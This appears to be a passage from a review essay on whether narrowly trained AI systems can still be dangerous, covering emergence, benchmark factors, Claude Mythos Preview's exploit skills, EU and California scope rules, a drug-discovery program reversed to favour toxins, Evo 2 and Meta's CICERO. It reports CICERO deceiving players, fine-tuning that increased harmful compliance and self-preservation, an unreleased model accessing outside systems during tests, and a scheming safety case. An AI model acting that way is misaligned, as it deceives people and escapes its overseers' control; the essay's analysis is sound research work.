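These errors mostly come from expecting too much of a model, whereas a developer who wrongly accepts the narrowness claim expects too little. The respondents also weren't AI researchers, and the models are now very old. The study is still useful evidence that people's ordinary way of judging ability doesn't fit language models well, and experts may share some of these habits.

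### Forecasts compared with experiments

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the side effects of narrow fine-tuning can be forecast. The researchers fine-tuned three models to show more of each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, honesty and power-seeking, using 50 example answers per trait, and measured the side effects on the other 23. They then compared several ways of predicting those side effects, with AI models as the forecasters, so the study doesn't measure how well human experts would do. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast ranked the side effects perfectly, and 0 that it was no use.

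| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

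Claude's forecasts were somewhat informative, but running the same training on another model predicted the effects about twice as well by this measure. Even instructing the model to show the trait, which takes almost no effort, gave a better forecast than Claude did. A developer who wants to know what narrow training will do would therefore probably learn more from a small experiment than from asking for an opinion.

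Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. Training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their tendency towards self-preservation. Much of the change did not depend on which trait was chosen. One model, for example, generally moved back towards its base model, as if any further training undid part of its assistant training. Such a general loss can't explain the insecure-code result, because fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the same result.

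Hunter and colleagues ran each fine-tuning once, and one AI judge did all the scoring. They also studied only propensities, so it is unknown whether forecasts of side effects on capabilities would be any better.

Training may make models better at predicting how they will generalise. *Training model to predict its own generalization* trained models to answer questions about how training on particular examples would change them. They did better than models without this training on some cases, including emergent misalignment, which the researchers now consider one of the less surprising forms of generalisation. The researchers have not yet tested the method on cases that are truly hard to predict.

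## Abilities that appeared in large models without being trained for

Researchers have argued for years about whether anyone can forecast a language model's abilities. As developers trained larger models, the models' error at predicting text fell about as much as expected, but some skills seemed to appear unpredictably. If skills can appear unpredictably, a developer who trained a model for another purpose might not know that it had become dangerous.

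### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) describes one of their examples, modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Models given two worked examples in the prompt did no better than chance until their training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, then improved rapidly. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities in an appendix, but noted that many abilities improve smoothly with size and some never rise above chance.

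The word "emergent" has since acquired several meanings. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), some researchers use it for any ability that a model has without explicit training, and others for abilities that appear sharply and unpredictably. An ability can fit the first definition but not the second if it grows slowly without anyone training for it. The first meaning matters more for judging whether a narrow objective can build general dangerous capabilities, because a system trained for one task would become generally dangerous by gaining abilities that nobody trained it to have. Suddenness matters mainly for testing, since it determines how long a reassuring test result stays valid.

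In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps in ability came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. If a model gets each of a task's ten steps right independently with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

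| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises its chance of completing the task from about 3% to 35%. A researcher who counted correct steps would report an improvement of less than a third, while one who counted finished tasks would report a twelvefold increase. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, a model would fail every question on a 100-question test of such tasks about nine times out of ten, and the researcher would probably conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" with different metrics or better statistics. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes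 the same pattern, in which exact-match scores jump while the probability the model gives each correct token rises smoothly.

The jumps can still be harmful. A cyberattack with one failed step usually fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. The 2023 argument is more useful as advice about warning signs. Someone who scored the separate steps would see a model at p = 0.7 as most of the way to a working attack, even though it nearly always fails to complete one.

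### Skills that do arrive abruptly

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, and that researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and inside single training runs.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, the prompt contained a list of numbers followed by the start of the same list, and the model had to continue the repeated list.

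At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some runs never did. Runs of the same size learned the skill at very different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average. The researchers also tracked the probability that a model gave to the right number, a continuous measure that avoids the scoring problem. The probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

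The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads drew on all earlier tokens about equally. Afterwards, one head picked out the preceding token and another picked out the number to copy, both of which the task required. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model saved just before it. The earlier version then recovered most of the missing performance. They found similar behaviour on three other simple tasks.

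These results are compatible with smooth averages, because if ten runs each acquire a skill suddenly but at different times, their average score rises gradually. But a developer releases one model from one run, so the average is only a rough guide to what that model can do. Testing one run also cannot establish what a second run on the same data would produce. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are very simple, so it is unclear whether a complicated skill such as hacking would also appear suddenly. A skill that needs hundreds of such patterns might improve gradually as they form one by one.

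Performance on complicated skills could also jump for a different reason. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which advanced skills require simpler ones, and a language model can combine two skills once its training texts have linked them often enough, either directly or through a chain of other skills. The links accumulate as training grows, and past a certain threshold, a small increase in training connects most of the skills. Nayak and Varshney accept that scoring affects what researchers see, but argue that the ability to combine skills has a real threshold. They also predict that performance can level off and then jump again. These conclusions follow from their assumptions about how skills depend on each other, which nobody has confirmed for a real language model.

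A skill that appears suddenly may still be predictable. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied small networks on parity tasks like those in the narrow-AI experiments. After calibrating their equations on the first skill, they could forecast when later skills would appear.

### What ordinary test scores have in common

A developer who wants to forecast a dangerous ability in a language model can start from the model's scores on ordinary tests. Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted average that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

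In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. The first component, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to maths and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

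They then used a model's three component scores, S₁ to S₃, to predict how often it would succeed at some harder task:

log(success / (1 − success)) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each task. The left side is the log-odds of success, so steady progress can look sudden when it is measured by the success rate. When the right side rises from −4 to −2, the success rate rises from 2% to 12%, and an equal rise from −2 to 0 takes it to 50%.

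Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The formula predicted the stronger models' results accurately even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance, and its predictions were much better than those based on the amount of training computation. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' scores. Those predictions depended heavily on the models' programming ability.

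Later studies have found a similar dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90%, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. In the same study, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.04, so two abilities can be almost unrelated even when one factor accounts for most of the variation overall.

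*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the check that comes closest to forecasting an untested ability. It covers 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Zhu then hid each of those four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the differences between models on the hidden benchmark, and three factors explained 81%.

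If hacking behaves like these work benchmarks, researchers could learn a good deal about how well a model can hack from its ordinary scores. A large gain in programming and general reasoning would then be a reason to test for hacking, whatever the developer trained the model to do. However, none of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tested hacking, and even with three factors, the typical prediction error was 0.43 of a standard deviation. An error that large could easily be the difference between a model that almost completes an attack and one that succeeds. The method also requires known scores on the dangerous task from a few models to fit its constants.

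The first component describes how models differ from one another, not how they work internally, so it does not show that language models contain a single general ability. Developers tend to adopt more computation, better data and better methods at the same time, and that alone would make the scores rise together. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Within a family of similarly trained models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

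### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict it to selected organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which reported Anthropic's tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and added that the same improvements made the model better at repairing security flaws.

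Anthropic says it did not set out to produce the model's dangerous ability, but the training data could still have included material on security, since any large collection of web pages and code is likely to contain plenty. Anthropic has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from that material and how much from general programming skill.

The size of the jump is better documented. Anthropic's researchers compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and later reported results on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). An exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The table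 combines these results with one from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full success on 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| CyberGym: share of known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
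| AISI's network attack: complete runs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's network attack: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The last two rows describe the same runs. Mythos Preview completed a little over a third more steps than Opus 4.6, and it was the first model to finish an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect, and here the all-or-nothing result is also the alarming one.

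Partial scores might have given some warning. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements, and Opus 4.6 managed some of them even though it never completed an attack. But the benchmark was released after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Cheng and colleagues say that no earlier public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what Mythos Preview could do.

In the version of the Firefox test described in the system card, nearly all successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not conclude that the model could break into a well-defended system.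 AISI also reported that the model failed to complete a second simulation, of industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the network simulation in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, also rose faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. It climbed between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as it had earlier, depending on where the company placed the start of the new trend. The estimate for the model itself is very uncertain. Anthropic credits the acceleration to advances by its human researchers and is keeping the details private. The faster rise fits the account by Carlini and colleagues, since a large general gain would be expected to raise hacking ability too. The commentator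 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model was roughly on trend for its larger size and release date but crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking ability became dangerous.

### What the outside review found

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collected the public evidence and treated finding software flaws separately from turning known flaws into working attacks.

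The evidence of a jump was strong for the second skill. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

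It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

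Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at building exploits around November 2026. The model came seven months earlier, which suggests that the timing was more surprising than the ability. Epoch AI's review neither supports nor undermines Anthropic's statement about training, because benchmark scores don't show how a model learned its abilities.

### Why broad models can't settle the question for narrow ones

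Mythos Preview is strong evidence against one common argument for the narrowness claim, that a model can't have a dangerous ability because nobody trained it to. But Anthropic calls it a general-purpose model, so the premise that the training data is narrow was false in this case. Its researchers credit improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which are most of what hacking requires. The case shows that the premise that skills won't transfer can fail when a model has learned skills closely resembling the dangerous one, since finding a flaw to repair it is nearly the same task as finding it to attack.

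A Go network has learned none of those skills. It could acquire an ability abruptly, as the Pythia models did, but the ability would still be one that helps it win at Go.

The studies of common factors have the same limit because they measured only language models trained on large and varied data. AlphaZero would get a perfect score on a test of Go but could not attempt the other tests. Including many systems like it would weaken the correlations between test scores, so a factor found among language models does not show that a strong Go program is probably also good at programming.

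To refute the narrowness claim for a task-specific system, researchers would need to find a dangerous ability in a system trained from random weights on narrow data alone. Neither Mythos Preview nor the models in the benchmark studies were trained that way. A model trained from scratch only on program code would be a harder case. Its purpose would sound narrow and its data would include no general web text, but it would still learn much of what Anthropic's researchers believe made Mythos Preview good at hacking, so the Go example gives its developer little reason to assume it is safe. Ruan and colleagues included StarCoder, a family of code models, and found that its general score rose with training computation in the same regular way as the other families' scores.

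## Where laws and laboratories draw the line, and task-specific systems that are dangerous anyway

Developers seldom write down why they consider a system too narrow to be dangerous. AI laws, however, have to define which systems they cover, and their drafters often publish their reasons. These scope rules are therefore useful evidence of how people make that judgment in practice. They need careful reading, because a legislature may exempt a system to reduce paperwork rather than because anyone thinks it is safe.

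### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives special duties to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition depends on what the model can do, whatever its training objective was.

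A company can't easily tell from this definition whether its own model is covered, so in July 2025 the European Commission added a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), that threshold still applied in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules.

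The Commission chose the threshold mostly for administrative reasons. It wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many companies have to apply them, and it thought a complete list of qualifying abilities was infeasible. Computing power combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a billion weights reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that computing power is "an imperfect proxy" for generality.

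Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²². The Commission's reason for raising it concerned who builds models below 10²³ rather than what those models can do. Its examples of such models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

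The Commission included the language condition because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission counts program code as text, so a large model trained only on code would pass the test.

A model that passes the test is still exempt if its abilities are narrow, and a model that fails it is still covered if its abilities are broad. The guidelines illustrate this with models that each took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold.

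| What the model does | Passes the two-part test | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad web data | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generates songs from a written prompt | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Sharpens images | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if it can do little else |
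| Models the weather | No | No, if it can do little else |

The condition in the last column is the claim that the model is narrow, and the provider has to judge whether it holds. A company that has tested its transcription model only on transcription doesn't know that the model can do little else. The chess model fails the two-part test because of its output format, which, as with the Go network, is weak evidence of what it learned. The Commission may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing models in four areas of thinking, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the scores into a single measure of generality.

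### Adapted models and risky uses

The Act's rules on fine-tuning are relevant to the adaptation premise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. The Commission wanted to let companies build on existing models without much extra regulation.

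For a model just above the threshold, a third of its original training compute is about 3 × 10²² operations. The STRATAGEM experiment trained a small language model on three games in about 30 hours of processor time. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would be about 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/300 of the limit. Further training can therefore measurably change a model's abilities without making the developer who does it the model's new provider.

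But the Act doesn't treat a general model as narrow just because someone has specialised it. The provider of the language model behind the parcel company's chatbot keeps its duties. If a provider fine-tunes its own model for a special purpose, the result is legally still the same model.

The Act also has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, which cover even narrow systems. In those fields, the EU has in effect rejected the domain premise. The rules were postponed and will now apply from December 2027. Mayer Brown attributes the delay to the time needed to prepare technical standards.

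Draft guidance from May 2026 would still exempt some narrow tasks within these fields. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, while one that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk. The classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and advertising. This is a reasonable way to deal with unfair hiring, but it wouldn't reveal an ability the provider doesn't know about.

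### California's three conditions

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, took a different approach in September 2025. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, contains the full text. The law applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model has to meet three conditions:

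1. Its developer trained it on a broad dataset.
2. Its developer designed it to produce general output.
3. People can adapt it to a wide range of distinct tasks.

The law doesn't cover a model that fails any one of these conditions. The dataset condition corresponds to the data premise, and the condition about adapting the model corresponds to the adaptation premise. The design condition is the least informative because it concerns what the developer meant to build, and a model can gain skills its developer didn't intend, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did with hacking.

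The law requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophes, such as an incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and more than 50 people die. If a specialised biology model gave the same help, the incident would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but they acknowledged that those companies' foundation models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year and favour criteria that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they train a model. Computing power meets these requirements fairly well. A rule based on what a model can do would fail the last one, because developers can't test a model before they train it.

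The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the 10²⁶ threshold matches the one in a 2023 federal order, which the government has since rescinded. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm).

### What expert reviews and company frameworks cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also limits itself to general-purpose AI, but its definition covers more scientific models, including some trained on a narrow subject. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, which models DNA, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many tasks. For example, a model trained to predict the shape of a protein can also help predict which other proteins it will interact with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise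 includes systems that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

The leading AI companies have their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set levels of dangerous capability and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one, or when the company can't rule out that it has. The models that first led to such safeguards, in 2025, included Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all general-purpose.

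Capability levels are a better basis for safety decisions than computing power because, in principle, they could apply to narrow models as easily as to general ones. But a company first has to choose which models to test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company had been confident in its models because tests showed that even the most advanced ones were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. If the strongest general model fails a test of hacking or biology, weaker general models will probably fail it too. The same inference doesn't work for a specialized model, which may be far better than the strongest general model at one thing.

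The frameworks also differ in whether they apply before a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests, and a rule that applied only from release would not have covered that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, includes regular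 risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them.

Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, a specialised program that designs new proteins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of restriction among the safeguards for high-risk tools.

### A drug-discovery program with its scoring reversed

The domain premise is doubtful for systems that design proteins, for example. The best-known case of the premise failing comes from drug discovery, and Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that proposed new molecules and scored each one, with a penalty for likely toxicity. Before a Swiss conference on the security risks of new technology, the company's researchers reversed the scoring so that the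 program favoured toxic molecules.

In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic. The researchers had not expected this to be so easy, and wrote that they had never seriously considered misuse in their years of work on drug design.

The program could not write an email or plan anything, so the data, solution and transfer premises may all have been true of it. It was still dangerous, because avoiding toxic molecules and finding them require the same knowledge, and a program without that knowledge would be useless for designing safe drugs. The adaptation premise didn't make it safe either, because the change was trivial.

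The experiment is far from showing that the program could produce a weapon. The researchers made none of the molecules, and many might have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still need a laboratory, controlled ingredients and skill in chemistry. Better evidence will be hard to get, because treaties and national laws restrict research on whether AI-designed toxins work.

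### Genome models and the data left out

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 is more like GPT-2 than a drug-discovery program is, because it was trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, using about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every major branch of life. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can generate new DNA sequences.

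The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data to make it harder to design such a virus with the model. In tests, the finished model's predictions about proteins from human viruses were little better than chance. This in effect made the data premise true for one dangerous subject, much as Bengio proposes to keep an agent ignorant of what it would need to escape.

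Other work in the field gives reason to take the precaution seriously. Researchers have used a model of this kind to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as the first design of a whole genome by generative AI. The virus infects only bacteria, but according to the Report, some models can also design pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents.

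Withholding data is a weaker safeguard once anyone can download the model, because a user may be able to train it further on what its developers left out. The Report warns that people can remove many of these protections from downloadable models, and that many have not been tested thoroughly. The safeguard therefore depends on the adaptation premise, which is doubtful for a model that has already learned a lot about related DNA.

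Most developers of biological tools don't take even this step. One survey cited in the Report found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source.

Executive Order 14110, a federal order issued in 2023, was one rule that accounted for such models. It required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold makes sense if a biology model can become dangerous with far less training than a chatbot. The order would have covered Evo 2, whose 40 billion weights and 9 trillion letters of training data come to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb for computing power. But the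 government rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. The other rules would treat Evo 2 quite differently.

| System | EU two-part test | California's SB 53 | 2023 federal order | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model, 10²⁴ operations | No | No | No | No |
| Web-text model, 10²⁴ operations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Evo 2, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
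| Reversed drug-discovery program | No | No | No | No |

Evo 2 fails the EU's test because it generates DNA rather than language, although the Commission could still decide that its abilities are broad enough. The drug-discovery program falls outside all four. It was far too small to meet any of the thresholds, and the Report discusses it as a narrow tool that illustrates similar risks.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

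Meta's CICERO, which plays the game Diplomacy, raises doubts about the domain premise. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's 2022 paper on the program, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, reports that CICERO played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the average of the human players, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

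CICERO combined a planning program, which predicted what the other players would do and chose moves, with a language model, which wrote messages to fit those moves. Meta's researchers tried to keep it honest by training the language model on messages they had classed as truthful and by tying each message to the moves CICERO was planning at the time. They described it as largely honest and helpful to its partners. On this account, CICERO might break a promise, but only because it had since changed its plan.

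Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024), using Meta's own game records. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. CICERO made the promise after agreeing to the attack, so a change of plan can't explain it. In another game, CICERO was offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

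Meta responded to the criticism by saying that CICERO was purely a research project and that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. Developers rarely make this claim of narrowness in public, and here it isn't quite accurate, because the language model was trained on internet text before any Diplomacy messages. Even if CICERO had been trained only on the game, its task was to win people's trust and use it, which is much closer to a dangerous skill than playing Go is.

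But CICERO may not have been especially good at deceiving people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports on two dozen games between CICERO and human players. CICERO consistently outplayed the humans, but it won mainly through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its success in the league is therefore weak evidence that it could have manipulated people outside the game, and better evidence that training a system on honest messages doesn't guarantee honest play when the game rewards betrayal.

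### Whether to favour narrow systems

Some people want policy to encourage narrow AI. Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with high levels of all three could replace people altogether and escape their control, whereas a system that lacks at least one can remain a tool. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, and more specialised systems would face lighter oversight.

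The proposal fits the evidence from game agents, whose skills stayed within worlds like those they trained in, and it overlaps with Bengio's and Drexler's ideas. In practice, though, many specialised products are general models underneath, and cutting such a model down to one task is hard. A regulator would therefore have to check how a developer built a system before granting it lighter treatment.

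The AI publication Transformer gives the main reply in *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can also write poetry. On this view, the first AI disasters to affect whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else.

That forecast is more plausible for biology than for hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general gains in programming and reasoning, but biological tools can become very good at biology without learning anything else, as the drug-discovery program did.

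The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Transformer accepts that losing control of AI is a risk that depends on general systems, and Aguirre accepts that powerful tools will be disruptive and need careful management. They differ mainly in which harm they want to prevent. Lighter oversight for specialised systems is reasonable if the concern is loss of control, because a program that proposes molecules has no way to resist its owners. It is a poor rule for preventing misuse, because the owners may use the program to do harm.

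Regulators could deny lighter oversight to tools that work in dangerous fields, as the 2023 order did for biology. But a threshold based on computing power would still miss small programs like the one in the drug-discovery experiment, so regulators would have to assess what each tool can do. The same tools help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, so every restriction on misuse also slows some of that work.

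## How to state the judgment for a given system and test it

To assess what a system can do, a developer or regulator needs a claim that a test could refute. Such a claim names the system, the dangerous tasks, how much adaptation of the system it allows for, and the result that would refute it. "This model only repairs code" is not testable in this way, because it describes the developer's purpose and no test result would contradict it.

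### Writing the claim

The claim could take this form:

> System S will succeed at dangerous tasks T at a rate below r after any adaptation within budget B. This claim rests on premises P. The developer will withdraw it if result R occurs and review it whenever S changes.

Vague wording in any of these places makes the claim hard to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether the system included memory, tools and other software around the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They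 recommended that such an argument specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model is assumed to lack.

The description of S should cover everything that went into the system, including any base model that someone else trained, and the tools it comes with. For T, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one of its examples, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. B should cover money, data and expertise, and should be too small for an untrained network of the same design to learn T. Otherwise the claim would be false for every network of that design, and testing it would reveal nothing about S.

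The developer can then turn each premise into a statement that someone else could check.

| Premise | Written statement | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A full list of what every part of the system learned from, with nothing relevant to T | A search of the data finds relevant material, or training on it improves a skill that T requires |
| Solution | The network's methods work only on its own task | The network uses the same method on a task with different rules |
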